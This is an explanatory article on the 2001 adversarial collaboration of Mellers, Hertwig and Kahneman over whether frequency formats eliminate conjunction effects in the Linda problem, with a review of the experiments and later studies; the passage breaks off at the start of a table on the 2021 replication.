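# The 2001 adversarial collaboration of Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman on the Linda problem

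## What did Kahneman and Hertwig disagree about?

Daniel Kahneman, of Princeton University, and Ralph Hertwig, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, disagreed about a well-known error in judgments of probability. Hertwig belonged to the research group of Gerd Gigerenzer, who had spent about a decade criticising Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Hertwig investigated the disagreement through adversarial collaboration, in which scholars who disagree do research together, using tests that both sides accept in advance. Barbara Mellers, of Ohio State University, served as arbiter, the neutral colleague who collects the data and settles disputes. The three published their paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, in *Psychological Science* in July 2001.

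### The Linda problem

The error is named after Linda, a fictional woman described as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave this description to 142 undergraduates and asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option.

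That answer breaks the conjunction rule, the law that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The same law holds for counts. If 10 of 100 women are bank tellers and 6 of those 10 are also feminists, there are fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. With any other numbers, feminist bank tellers still can never outnumber bank tellers, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

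Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, even though feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. To test this explanation, they had 88 students rank eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Other people ranked the same statements by probability, and the two sets of average ranks correlated at .98. Statistical training made no difference to the probability ranking. Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller".

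Tversky and Kahneman ran the problem in two designs, and the choice between them later became half of the disagreement. In a within-subjects design the same people judge both statements and can compare them, while in a between-subjects design separate groups judge one statement each. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap when they saw both statements, but in both designs the undergraduates gave "bank teller and feminist" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4 (a rank of 1 meant most probable).

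### Why counts entered the dispute

The same 1983 article also reported a way to remove most of the error. Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of adult men and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of the respondents, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fell in each group, the share dropped to 25%. It dropped to 11% among people who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Researchers describe questions that ask for a count instead of a probability as having a frequency format.

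Gigerenzer made the finding part of a larger claim in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). He started from the frequentist view that probability theory covers long-run frequencies and does not apply to a single case such as Linda's job. On that view, the 85% had not violated the theory. He reasoned that if the untrained mind also works with frequencies, people should do well when a question asks for them, and he listed several supposed errors that seemed to vanish in this way. For Linda, he relied on two experiments that Klaus Fiedler had published in 1988, in which 91% and 83% of participants broke the conjunction rule when they ranked the statements by probability, compared with 22% and 17% when they gave counts.

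In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) told 20 students about an opinion poll of 200 women who shared Linda's features and asked how many of the women were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of the students broke the conjunction rule. In a new sample given the same wording, 3 of 23 did, so the error seems to be rare in this format rather than absent.

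By then nobody disputed that counts help people who see both items, but researchers disagreed about why. Tversky and Kahneman held that counts supply cues to set inclusion, because someone who thinks of 100 individual men can picture one group within another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that counts make the question clearer, because "how many" is much less ambiguous than "probable". In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, conceivable or well supported by what one has just heard. On any of those meanings, it is sensible to prefer the feminist bank teller, since the description offers no support for "bank teller".

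Hertwig and Gigerenzer had decent evidence for this. They asked students to explain the key term to an imaginary participant with weak German. The students produced 39 paraphrases of "probability", 7 of them mathematical, and 55 of "frequency", all but one of them about numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then removed the supposed cues from the counting question, first by describing a single woman instead of a group and then by also omitting the group's size. Error rates stayed low, at 20% and 16%. When they put both cues into a question about probability, 67% of participants still made the error.

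These numbers support the clearer-meaning account, though not decisively. Even in the barest version, people had to say how many of "these women" were bank tellers, as a number out of a total, which already encourages them to think of individuals in a set. A defender of the inclusion account could say that the main cue was still present.

### The 1996 experiment

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, part of a long reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) set up a test of why asking for counts reduces the error. If counts help by revealing that one set includes the other, they can only help people who see both sets, so the error should return when separate groups judge the two items. But if the error occurs only with questions about single events, asking for counts should eliminate it whether the same people or separate groups judge the items.

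They asked Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description and to say how many belonged to certain categories, on an 11-step scale from small numbers to large ones. Thirty-six students judged "high school teachers", "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists". Another 33 judged only the teachers and the bank tellers, and 31 judged only the teachers and the "bank tellers and active feminists". The teachers were a filler item, an extra category judged alongside those being tested.

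Of the 36 people who saw everything, 64% gave answers consistent with the conjunction rule, a majority but well below Hertwig and Gigerenzer's figures. The pattern reversed between the separate groups, where the median answer was "13–20" for "bank tellers" and "more than 50" for "bank tellers and active feminists". Chance would produce such a difference less than once in a hundred times. This is a conjunction effect, meaning a higher average estimate for "A and B" than for the less likely of the two alone. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people estimate counts by resemblance too, and correct themselves only when they notice that one set contains the other.

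Gigerenzer replied in the same issue of the journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). He denied ever having claimed that using counts eliminates every error, and pointed to models from his group that predict when judgments of frequency go wrong. He responded briefly to the new Linda result, arguing that the conjunction rule requires consistency and that nobody had been inconsistent, because the effect depends on never showing the two items to the same person.

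Gigerenzer was logically right that comparing two groups' answers can't show that any one person was inconsistent. A student who answers 60 for feminist bank tellers might have answered 200 for bank tellers if asked, and an answer of 60 alone doesn't violate any rule of probability. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that this would hold even if every estimate in one group were higher than every estimate in the other, but they thought it was irrelevant. A drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient has taken both, and they argued that two random groups can likewise show that people are disposed to answer inconsistently. In a postscript they added that the result needs an explanation whether or not one calls it an error, and that Gigerenzer had offered none.

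They also had reasons to prefer separate groups. A person who sees both items may guess what the researcher is after and correct the answer, so the result shows whether the heuristic or the rule prevailed. Separate groups show the effect of the heuristic alone. The 1983 article also pointed out that outside the laboratory, a doctor or a judge usually weighs one event, with nobody to suggest the comparison.

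Hertwig also distrusted the design because people who judge a single item do so in the context it brings to mind, so two groups may use different standards. Hertwig and Gigerenzer quoted a 1990 warning that researchers should be extremely cautious about such comparisons. Barbara Mellers, who later served as arbiter, was one of the three psychologists who wrote it.

They also cited estimates of how many seven-letter words of two kinds appear in 2,000 words of a novel. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has an "n" in sixth place, so words with an "n" in sixth place must be at least as common as words ending in "ing". Separate groups of 31 students estimated on average 425 words ending in "ing" and 212 with an "n" in sixth place, which is impossible. A group that saw both questions estimated 282 and 457. Kahneman could have cited the same figures in his own favour. The two camps largely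 agreed on what results each design would produce, but disagreed about which design was useful for studying reasoning.

### What "and" means

Tversky died in June 1996, shortly before the exchange appeared, and Kahneman continued the argument. Hertwig's next objection, which concerned the word "and", was narrower than Gigerenzer's and easier to test.

Asking for counts removes the ambiguity of "probable" but not of "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues to the party", the phrase "friends and colleagues" covers everyone in either group, which is the union reading. The conjunction rule applies only to the intersection reading, in which the phrase covers only people who are both. Suppose that the example above, with 10 bank tellers and 6 feminist bank tellers, has 60 feminists in all. The intersection is then 6 and the union is 64. If one participant in five took "bank tellers and feminists"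 as the union, the rest took it as the intersection, and all of them counted perfectly, their average answer would be 17.6. Because that is well above 10, it would look exactly like a conjunction effect.

Hertwig had come to this idea through an odd result of his own. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) recalled in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* that in 1995 he had asked 25 people to rank "bank tellers", "active feminists" and "bank tellers and active feminists" by frequency, and 21 of them broke the conjunction rule. Asking about frequencies was supposed to prevent this error. The ranking task may have been partly responsible, since ranking produces more errors than estimating does, but the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" also looked like a possible cause.

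The objection did not apply to the original Linda problem. "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" describes one woman, so it is hard to read as a union. Tversky and Kahneman had also tested a similar concern in 1983, using a question about whether the tennis player Björn Borg would lose the first set but win the match. They asked 56 students which sequences of sets fitted the statement, and almost all of them required both parts to be true. But in 1996 Kahneman and Tversky had joined two plural nouns, "bank tellers and active feminists", and Hertwig argued that this construction is the most ambiguous.

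In 1997 he tested a replacement on students at the University of Munich. The study was not published separately, but Mellers and colleagues reported its results in a footnote. Three groups of 30 estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fell into a category, with high school teachers again as the filler item.

| Category | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" | 132 | 95 | 149 |
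| "bank tellers and active feminists" | 337 | 250 | 293 |
| "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" | 125 | 23 | 171 |

Hertwig reproduced the 1996 effect with "and", but it disappeared with "who are". Of the people who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked, unprompted, whether it meant the union or the intersection. The experimenter told them to use whichever reading seemed most appropriate. Hertwig concluded that at least some of Kahneman and Tversky's participants had probably taken "and" as a union, and that the test was therefore invalid.

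The participants' questions are good evidence that the phrase confused people, but the means are weaker evidence that clear wording eliminates the effect. Estimates varied so widely that the difference between 132 and 125 has a standard error of about 41, and a real conjunction effect of 70 women could have gone undetected in groups of this size. The medians, 95 and 23, support Hertwig's view, but the study could not show why "who are" worked. The words might have removed an ambiguity, or they might have pointed people to the subset, acting as another cue to inclusion.

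Kahneman took the second view. When the joint work began, he conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe that the participants in 1996 had understood it as a union. He maintained that they had pictured a typical feminist bank teller and judged by resemblance to her, and that the restrictive phrase "who are" had strongly prompted the Munich students to think of an intersection.

Hertwig had reproduced the 1996 effect and accepted it, but he still denied that it showed people judging counts by representativeness. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which turned the original 1983 sentence about Linda into a question about numbers. He expected this to rule out the union reading. Kahneman agreed to use the wording in the joint experiments and expected the effect to survive.

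## What did each side predict, and what did the three experiments find?

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that the plain "and" used in 1996 could produce a conjunction effect, and neither expected one with "bank tellers who are feminists". Kahneman predicted an effect with "bank tellers and are feminists", while Hertwig predicted none.

Kahneman also proposed the phrase "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and" to misread, and predicted that it would produce an effect too. Mellers and colleagues did not report a prediction from Hertwig for this phrase, though his account implies that it should produce no effect.

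The test therefore depended mostly on the "and are" wording. Hertwig's explanation would look right if the effect appeared with "and" but not with "and are", whereas misreading "and" could hardly be the cause if the effect appeared equally with both.

### The questions and the estimates

Mellers ran three experiments, each with separate groups of participants. Each participant read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted one target item, such as "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and feminists". Participants also judged James, a fictional man from a bohemian family who had a gift for comedy, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. James sounds like an artist, not a Republican, so "artists" was the likely item and "Republicans" the unlikely one.

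The table gives the mean estimates. A dagger marks a statistically significant conjunction effect.

| Item | Linda, Exp. 1 | Linda, Exp. 2 | Linda, Exp. 3 | James, Exp. 1 | James, Exp. 2 | James, Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely item ("feminists", "artists") | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Unlikely item ("bank tellers", "Republicans") | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
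| "and" | 39.9† | 30.4† | 26.4† | 33.1 | 42.7† | 22.9† |
| "and are" | 40.2† | 21.8 | 22.8† | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4† |
| "bank tellers who are feminists", "Republicans who are artists" | 34.6† | 23.1 | – | 26.5 | 24.0 | – |
| "feminists who are bank tellers", "artists who are Republicans" | 27.6 | – | – | 29.5 | – | – |
| "feminist bank tellers", "Republican artists" | 32.3† | – | – | 26.0 | – | – |

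### Experiment 1: one filler item

The first experiment kept the single filler item that Kahneman, Tversky and Hertwig had all used before. The filler was "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James. Undergraduates at Ohio State University, about 108 in each group, answered the questions at home as part of a longer questionnaire and received course credit.

For Linda, Kahneman was right about "and are". The two means that matter are 40.2 for "and are", with a standard error of 2.7, and 24.6 for "bank tellers", with a standard error of 1.9. (The standard error measures how much a mean would typically vary from one sample to the next.) The difference and its own standard error are:

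40.2 − 24.6 = 15.6

√(2.7² + 1.9²) ≈ 3.3

The difference is nearly five times its standard error, and a ratio of about two is enough for significance at the usual 5% level. The means for "and" and "and are" were also practically identical, at 39.9 and 40.2, as Kahneman's account implies but Hertwig's does not. "Feminist bank tellers" also produced an effect, as Kahneman had predicted.

But "bank tellers who are feminists" also produced an effect, although both men had predicted that it wouldn't. Only "feminists who are bank tellers" produced none. Its mean was 7 points lower, even though the two phrases describe the same women. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it may be partly luck, but it suggests that people were responding to the phrasing as well as to the set of women described.

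The James story produced no conjunction effect with any phrase, not even "Republicans and artists". Neither side had expected this. Mellers and colleagues offered two explanations after the fact. First, the estimates for "artists" and "Republicans" were only 12.1 points apart, compared with 33.5 for "feminists" and "bank tellers", which left less room for a combined estimate to rise above the lower one. Second, the filler may have caused the narrow gap. Participants thought more people like James were unemployed (55.3) than were artists (41.0), but that fewer people like Linda were high school teachers (34.8) than were feminists (58.1). The researchers suspected that a filler with a higher estimate than the likely item pushes the two target estimates closer together.

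In the abstract, Mellers and colleagues wrote that frequency formats "did not eliminate conjunction effects with any of the phrases". That is a fair summary of the Linda results for the disputed phrases, but it leaves out James, for whom Experiment 1 produced no conjunction effects.

### Experiment 2: no filler items

The authors had agreed that each side could propose one more study after the first. Hertwig went first and proposed removing the fillers, because they seemed to have affected the Linda and James problems differently. Ohio State undergraduates, about 96 in each group, earned $1 for answering three problems, each with one target item.

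The third problem was adapted from one that Tversky and Kahneman published alongside the Linda problem in 1983. It concerned Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and was good at mathematics in school. In the original, 92% of undergraduates thought it more probable that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby than that he plays jazz for a hobby.

This time Hertwig's predictions came true. "And" still produced a conjunction effect, but "and are" and "who are" did not. The same calculation as before, now with standard errors of 2.1 and 2.0, gives:

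21.8 − 21.4 = 0.4

√(2.1² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.9

With a margin of two standard errors either way, the experiment could have missed a true effect of about 6 people in 100, but not one of 15.6, as in Experiment 1. The mean for "and are" was also significantly lower than the mean for "and". The Bill problem showed the same pattern, though Mellers and colleagues did not print the numbers.

Kahneman wrote that the effect's disappearance completely surprised him. None of the three researchers had expected the wordings "and" and "and are" to produce matching results in one experiment and different results in another.

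The James results in Experiment 2 received little discussion, but they include the largest effect of wording in the paper. The mean was 42.7 for "Republicans and artists" and only 20.0 for "Republicans and are artists". Some participants may have taken "and" as a union, counting everybody in either group. They should answer at least 45.1, the mean for "artists" alone, and at most 64.9, the sum of the two single means. If everybody else answered 20.0 on average, between 51% and 90% of participants must have taken "and" as a union to produce the gap. The same calculation for Linda gives between 18% and 33%, which is easy to believe. The range for James is high, but Republican artists may be unusual enough that people more readily take the phrase to mean two groups.

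### Experiment 3: five fillers and a ranking

Kahneman suspected that people who see a phrase in isolation analyse it, while people who also see a filler compare the two as wholes, which is how the representativeness heuristic works. He therefore proposed a study with more fillers. Volunteers in a class at the University of California, Berkeley, about 40 in each group, saw the target item with five fillers. They ranked all six categories from most to least frequent, then estimated how many of the 100 people belonged to each. The Linda fillers, such as psychiatric social workers and members of the League of Women Voters, were close copies of the five that Tversky and Kahneman had used in 1983.

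Conjunction effects now occurred with both "and" and "and are", for James as well as Linda. The means for the two wordings did not differ significantly.

Experiment 3 supports Kahneman less strongly than Experiment 1 does, because its groups were so small. All four effects are between 2.1 and 2.5 times their standard errors, only just enough for significance. For Linda, the mean for "and" was 3.6 points above the mean for "and are", with a standard error of about 4.7, so a gap as large as the 8.6 points in Experiment 2 could easily have gone undetected. It's also uncertain how much the "and are" effect recovered. It rose from 0.4 in Experiment 2 to 8.5 in Experiment 3, but that rise is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The fall from 15.6 in Experiment 1 to 0.4 in Experiment 2 is about 3.5 times its standard error and is much harder to attribute to chance.

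### Answers that added up to 100

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on part of the explanation. Both thought that when people see a filler, they judge the target item by comparison with it, which makes conjunction effects more likely.

Their best evidence was that about two thirds of the participants in Experiment 1, compared with one third in Munich, gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to 100. Nobody had told them to make the estimates add up to 100, and there was no reason to, since a woman like Linda might be neither a teacher nor a bank teller. The participants who did this were evidently dividing 100 women between two categories.

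Dividing 100 women between two categories in proportion to resemblance could produce a conjunction effect. Suppose someone thinks Linda resembles a teacher and a feminist bank teller equally well, but a bank teller only a quarter as well. They would estimate 50 feminist bank tellers when dividing the women between teachers and feminist bank tellers, but only 20 bank tellers when dividing them between teachers and bank tellers.

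In Experiment 1, people whose answers added up to 100 showed conjunction effects with "and", "and are" and "who are". The others showed the effect only with "and are". Hertwig used this difference between the groups to explain why "who are" had produced an effect in Ohio but not in Munich.

The continued effect of "and are" fits neither Hertwig's nor Kahneman's account well. Hertwig had picked that wording because it was supposed to be clear, yet it still had an effect in a group where the ambiguous "and" no longer did. The subgroup comparison also has a statistical problem, because participants decided for themselves whether to make their answers add up. In Munich, they did so more often with "and" than with "who are". When the wording influences who ends up in the subgroup, the people being compared are no longer random samples and may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

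### Hertwig's reading

Hertwig thought that a misread "and" explained Experiment 2 well, because only the ambiguous phrase produced an effect there. He accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3, but thought it was too early to rule out an effect when people compare items. The ambiguity might, for example, influence whether they divide up the 100.

Hertwig explained the results of the other two experiments by their fillers, which he considered superfluous in a design where nobody sees both critical items. Between Experiments 2 and 3, the mean for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the means for "and are" (21.8 to 22.8) and "feminists" (47.7 to 47.9) barely changed. The James problem showed the same pattern, with the mean for "Republicans" falling from 19.8 to 12.7. The conjunction effect returned because the estimate for the unlikely item dropped, and Hertwig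 concluded that researchers can make such effects appear or disappear through their choice of fillers.

The results of Experiment 3 support him. With five fillers, the mean estimate for the unlikely single item fell by 7.1 points in both stories, a little over twice the standard error each time. In Experiment 1, however, the mean for "bank tellers" was slightly higher with one filler (24.6) than with none, and the effect arose because the mean for the combined phrase, "and are," was 40.2 instead of 21.8. Hertwig's suggestion that fillers make people weigh the relative support for two categories may explain both patterns, but he did not work out how, and he asked for experiments that would vary the fillers systematically.

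### Kahneman's reading

Kahneman distinguished between thinking of a category's members and thinking of the properties of a typical member. He thought that the second comes quickly and without effort, while thinking about members usually takes deliberate reasoning. On this view, conjunction effects normally occur, even when people are asked for counts, unless something strong blocks them. He described Hertwig as starting from the opposite assumption, that people asked for a count think about members and go wrong only if they misread the phrase.

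Kahneman argued that in Experiments 1 and 3, comparing the target with fillers encouraged people to form a single picture of a feminist bank teller, whether the phrase was "and" or "and are". In Experiment 2, he said, people had only one item to consider, so they thought analytically and noticed that "and are" restricts the group. He added that people ranked the fillers in Experiment 3 as one would expect if they were judging by resemblance. For Linda, they ranked League of Women Voters members first, ahead of elementary school teachers, although teachers are surely far more common.

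Kahneman considered the ambiguity hypothesis "conclusively rejected" by Experiments 1 and 3, and saw no reason to think that the union reading had affected Experiment 2 when it had not affected the others. That inference is the weakest step in his argument, because his own explanation is that people understood "and are" differently once the fillers were gone, and they could have understood "and" differently too. If seeing one item made them analytical, he also needs to explain why they still gave high estimates for "and". One obvious answer is that some of them analysed the phrase and concluded that it meant the union.

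Kahneman also described the effects of "and" as stable across all the experiments. They were fairly stable for Linda, at 15.3, 9.0 and 12.1 points, but less so for James, at 4.2, 22.9 and 10.2 points. The 4.2-point effect was not significant.

Kahneman admitted that he had come up with his explanation after seeing the results. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he joked that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away an unwelcome result. But his explanation still makes predictions. If people in Experiment 2 avoided the error by thinking carefully, then slightly distracting them or putting them in a good mood should bring the error back with the wording "and are". Having people read the items aloud in Experiment 1 should reduce the error, perhaps even with "and".

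Some recent work supports a point both men accepted, that comparison matters. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, had 56 people estimate how often colours, shapes and patterns occurred, singly and combined. Errors became as common as in the classic problems only when participants ranked several statements at once or had to keep their earlier estimates in mind. This fits the idea that fillers matter, but the three researchers attributed the errors more to the structure of the task than to representativeness. Their participants judged both single and combined features, so the study does not test what happens when separate groups see one item each.

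Hertwig wanted to know whether judging the phrase alone would also remove the effect when the question asks for a probability. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, separate groups rated Linda on a six-point scale of probability. The mean was 2.43 for "bank teller" and 3.38 for "bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Everyone also rated two of the 1983 fillers, so the effect holds up when people have something to compare, but the study can't show whether it would survive without the fillers.

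### Were the fillers responsible?

Hertwig and Kahneman both built their explanations on the fillers, but Mellers never randomly assigned people to see fillers or not. The evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Participants in Experiment 1 did a long questionnaire at home for course credit, while those in Experiment 2 received a dollar for three problems. A short paid task might make people read more carefully, which would produce the deliberate thinking that Kahneman described even if the fillers made no difference. Experiment 3 took place in a classroom on another campus and added both the ranking and the extra fillers, so nobody can tell which of the two lowered the estimates for "bank tellers" and "Republicans".

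Experiment 2 also left out "feminist bank tellers", which would have been the most direct test of whether the effect survives with neither a filler nor an "and". Hertwig and colleagues later found no effect when people judged that phrase alone. But Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found an effect for Linda with "and are" and no fillers, so removing the fillers does not always eliminate the effect.

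By the end, Hertwig acknowledged that the ambiguity of "and" is only one of the factors behind conjunction effects in judgments of counts. Kahneman acknowledged that the experiments had identified conditions in which people override the representativeness heuristic, and that there may be other such conditions. They still disagreed about how people think when they compare a target with a filler, and about what changes when people judge the target alone.

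## Have later studies settled whether people misread "and"?

Later studies have not entirely settled the question. Some people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, and their answers alone can produce a conjunction effect. But people also break the conjunction rule when the wording is clear, even after confirming that they understood it.

In the 2001 paper, Kahneman proposed asking people to mark on a Venn diagram which women they had counted, and Hertwig carried out that test. Kahneman also expected distraction or a good mood to bring the error back, and reading aloud to reduce it. Neither Hertwig nor the team that repeated the 2001 experiment in 2021 tested any of these predictions.

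### Hertwig's diagram test

Hertwig and colleagues asked 119 people in Berlin, mostly students, how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single phrase, with no filler items. Participants then received a drawing of two overlapping circles, one for bank tellers and one for active feminists, and shaded the area that matched their answer.

Of the 59 people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists", 45 shaded the intersection and estimated 10.2 women on average. The other 14 shaded the union and estimated 59.1. Together they give the overall mean:

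(45 × 10.2 + 14 × 59.1) / 59 ≈ 21.8

A separate group gave a mean of 7.1 for "bank tellers", so the phrase produced a conjunction effect of 14.7 women. The 14 participants who read "and" as a union, a quarter of the total, accounted for about four fifths of this effect. If they had answered like the others, the effect would have been only 3.1, which is not significant.

Most of these people probably read the phrase as a union. While making their estimates, 27 of the 59 asked the experimenter what "and" meant. The average of 59.1 is also about right for a union, which has to include all the feminists. In Experiment 2 of the 2001 paper, the mean for "feminists" alone was 47.7.

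A reviewer worried that people had shaded the diagram to justify their estimates. Hertwig and colleagues replied that participants had judged only one item, so they had no mistake to cover up. That doesn't quite answer the worry, because participants were told to shade an area that matched a quantity. Someone who had reached a high number by judging resemblance might have shaded a large area because the number was large. Some people who judged "feminist bank tellers" did use area this way, shading only part of the overlap to show that the group was small.

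The test also does not rule out a smaller effect of resemblance. The difference of 3.1 women has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6, so people who read the phrase correctly could still have overestimated by as many as 9 women in 100. Hertwig also did not test "and are", the wording he and Kahneman had disagreed about.

### Errors despite a correct reading

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, had already looked for errors that a misread "and" could not explain. They asked people to imagine 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians and to pick the largest of three groups: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, and those with blond hair and without blue eyes. The third option discouraged people from reading "blond hair" as "blond hair but not blue eyes".

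According to Hertwig and colleagues, 46% of participants chose "blond hair and blue eyes", and 61% chose one of the two combined groups. Neither can be larger than the group of all blond people. Tentori and colleagues also asked whether the combined description implied the single description, and most participants understood that it did. That answer is correct only if "and" means the intersection, since someone with blond hair *or* blue eyes might not be blond.

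The same three researchers, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, then tried bets in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004). They had people divide money among bets on one event, on that event with a second, and on that event without the second. They reminded people that both parts of a combined bet had to come true. At the same stakes, a combined bet could never pay more than the single-event bet, so the researchers counted any money put on a combined bet as an error. The average error rate was 76%. Hertwig and colleagues objected that nobody had taken the bets without the reminder, so its effect on how people read "and" was unknown. They are right that the effect wasn't measured, but that doesn't explain why so many people made the error after reading the reminder.

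Hertwig and colleagues had a better reply to the Scandinavian problem. They gave it to 76 German speakers at a summer camp in Sweden and asked them for a number for each group instead of having them choose one. Only 17% gave a higher number for "blond hair and blue eyes" than for blond hair or for blue eyes. The researchers compared this with Tentori's 61%, but 46% is the fairer comparison because the 61% includes people who chose "blond hair and not blue eyes".

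Even so, the drop is large, and Hertwig and colleagues thought that the choice itself might have caused errors. Someone who thinks two groups are the same size still has to pick one. People also usually rank things that don't overlap, such as billionaires or universities, so they may assume that the groups in the question don't overlap either.

This result gives little support to the idea that people misread "and". Both teams used the phrase "blond hair and blue eyes", which describes one set of people with two features, and Hertwig and colleagues had chosen the problem partly because its "and" was fairly clear. If errors fell while the phrase stayed the same, something other than the phrase was causing them.

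The estimates for the Swedish camp were not fully coherent either, although participants mostly obeyed the conjunction rule. The number of blond people with blue eyes and the number without should add up to the number of blond people. On average, participants gave 39.8 and 29.9 for these two groups, a total of 69.7, but put the number of blond people at 55.6.

### The reply to Hertwig

Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two experiments using Hertwig's procedure for checking how people read "and". They concluded that their results "overtly contradict" his data and claims. In a later chapter, *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, Tentori accepted that misunderstandings had somewhat inflated the original error rates, but maintained that the error remains common when researchers check people's readings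 with Venn diagrams. She added that with careful wording and a suitable story it can affect more than half of judgments. Moro (2009), in *On the nature of the conjunction fallacy*, had reviewed the evidence and also thought it weighed against misunderstanding as the main cause.

Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, used a Venn diagram in one of two experiments to check how people understood "and" when judging the likelihood of combined statements about Linda. Some participants read a combined statement as a union, and others read it to mean that one part was true and the other false.

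This supports Hertwig's point that some people misread "and", but Lu's explanation of the error does not depend on that misreading. Lu proposed that people ignore whatever two statements share. Someone who compares "bank teller" with "bank teller and feminist" therefore ends up comparing "bank teller" with "feminist" and picks the more likely one. Lu also found that errors were more common when the two parts differed more in likelihood.

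Hertwig and colleagues had also proposed that people sometimes read "and" to mean that one event causes the other. They asked 80 students which was more probable: that teenage smoking in Germany would fall by at least 15%, or that the tobacco tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall by that much. Sixty-four students chose the second option, which breaks the conjunction rule. When asked which wording best matched their understanding, 35 of the 64 preferred "and then", "and therefore" or a phrase calling the tax the cause. Fourteen of the 16 students who obeyed the rule preferred the plain "and".

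Hertwig and colleagues suspected that many students had judged how likely smoking was to fall *if* the tax rose. That conditional probability can be higher than the probability that smoking falls at all. In a further experiment, one group of 49 students estimated the probability of the joint statement and another estimated the conditional probability. Their average estimates were almost identical, at 26.1% and 27%.

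Tentori and Crupi had a strong objection, which Lu summarises: a richer meaning of "and" often leaves the conjunction rule in force. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" can be true only if smoking falls, so it cannot be more probable than the fall in smoking alone. The rule stops applying only if people drop the question of whether the tax will rise:

P(tax rises and smoking falls) = P(tax rises) × P(smoking falls if tax rises)

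Similar averages can't show why people left out the first factor. They may have misunderstood the question, or understood it and then imagined the tax increase so readily that they forgot it might not happen. Tentori and colleagues argued in 2004 that using the conditional probability in this way only explains how people arrive at the error. Hertwig and colleagues accepted that some people may make a genuine error, since 29 of the 64 students who broke the rule had preferred the plain "and".

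### Counts without a total

In *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) returned to the older question of why counts help. In earlier studies, the counting questions had usually mentioned a total, such as 100 women, while the probability questions had not. The researchers varied the type of question and the mention of a total separately, giving each of 193 students one of six versions of the Linda problem. Each version asked about bank tellers, feminists and feminist bank tellers. The table shows the percentage of students who broke the conjunction rule.

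| | Ranking by probability | Estimating probability | Estimating a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "100 women who are like Linda" | 74 | 33 | 31 |
| Without a stated total | 71 | 68 | 60 |

Counts helped little, if at all, when the question gave no total, and no more than numerical probabilities when it did. With only about 32 students per version, a modest advantage for counts could have gone undetected, but the difference between 60% and 31% is harder to attribute to chance. The counting question used the ambiguous phrase "bank tellers and feminists" both times, so a change in wording can't explain the drop.

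These results favour Tversky and Kahneman's view that counts help by letting people see that one set lies inside another. They are also relevant to the experiments in which Hertwig and Gigerenzer removed the group's size but still asked for a number out of a total. In another experiment, Neace and colleagues found that having people answer in the form "___ out of ___" reduced errors from 56% to 36%, though they also changed the statements from "Linda is" to "are".

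The 36% is informative in itself because that version used Hertwig's "and are" wording for the combined item ("are bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement"). In two experiments, a third or slightly more of the students still broke the conjunction rule with this wording, even though they saw all three items and were given a total.

### The 2021 replication

Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the central comparison of the 2001 paper with 1,032 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each person read about both Linda and James and judged one item for each, and each group had between 252 and 260 people. There were no filler items, so the closest comparison is Experiment 2, which had about 96 people per group.

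| Item | Linda, Exp. 2 | Linda, 2021 | James, Exp. 2 | James, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
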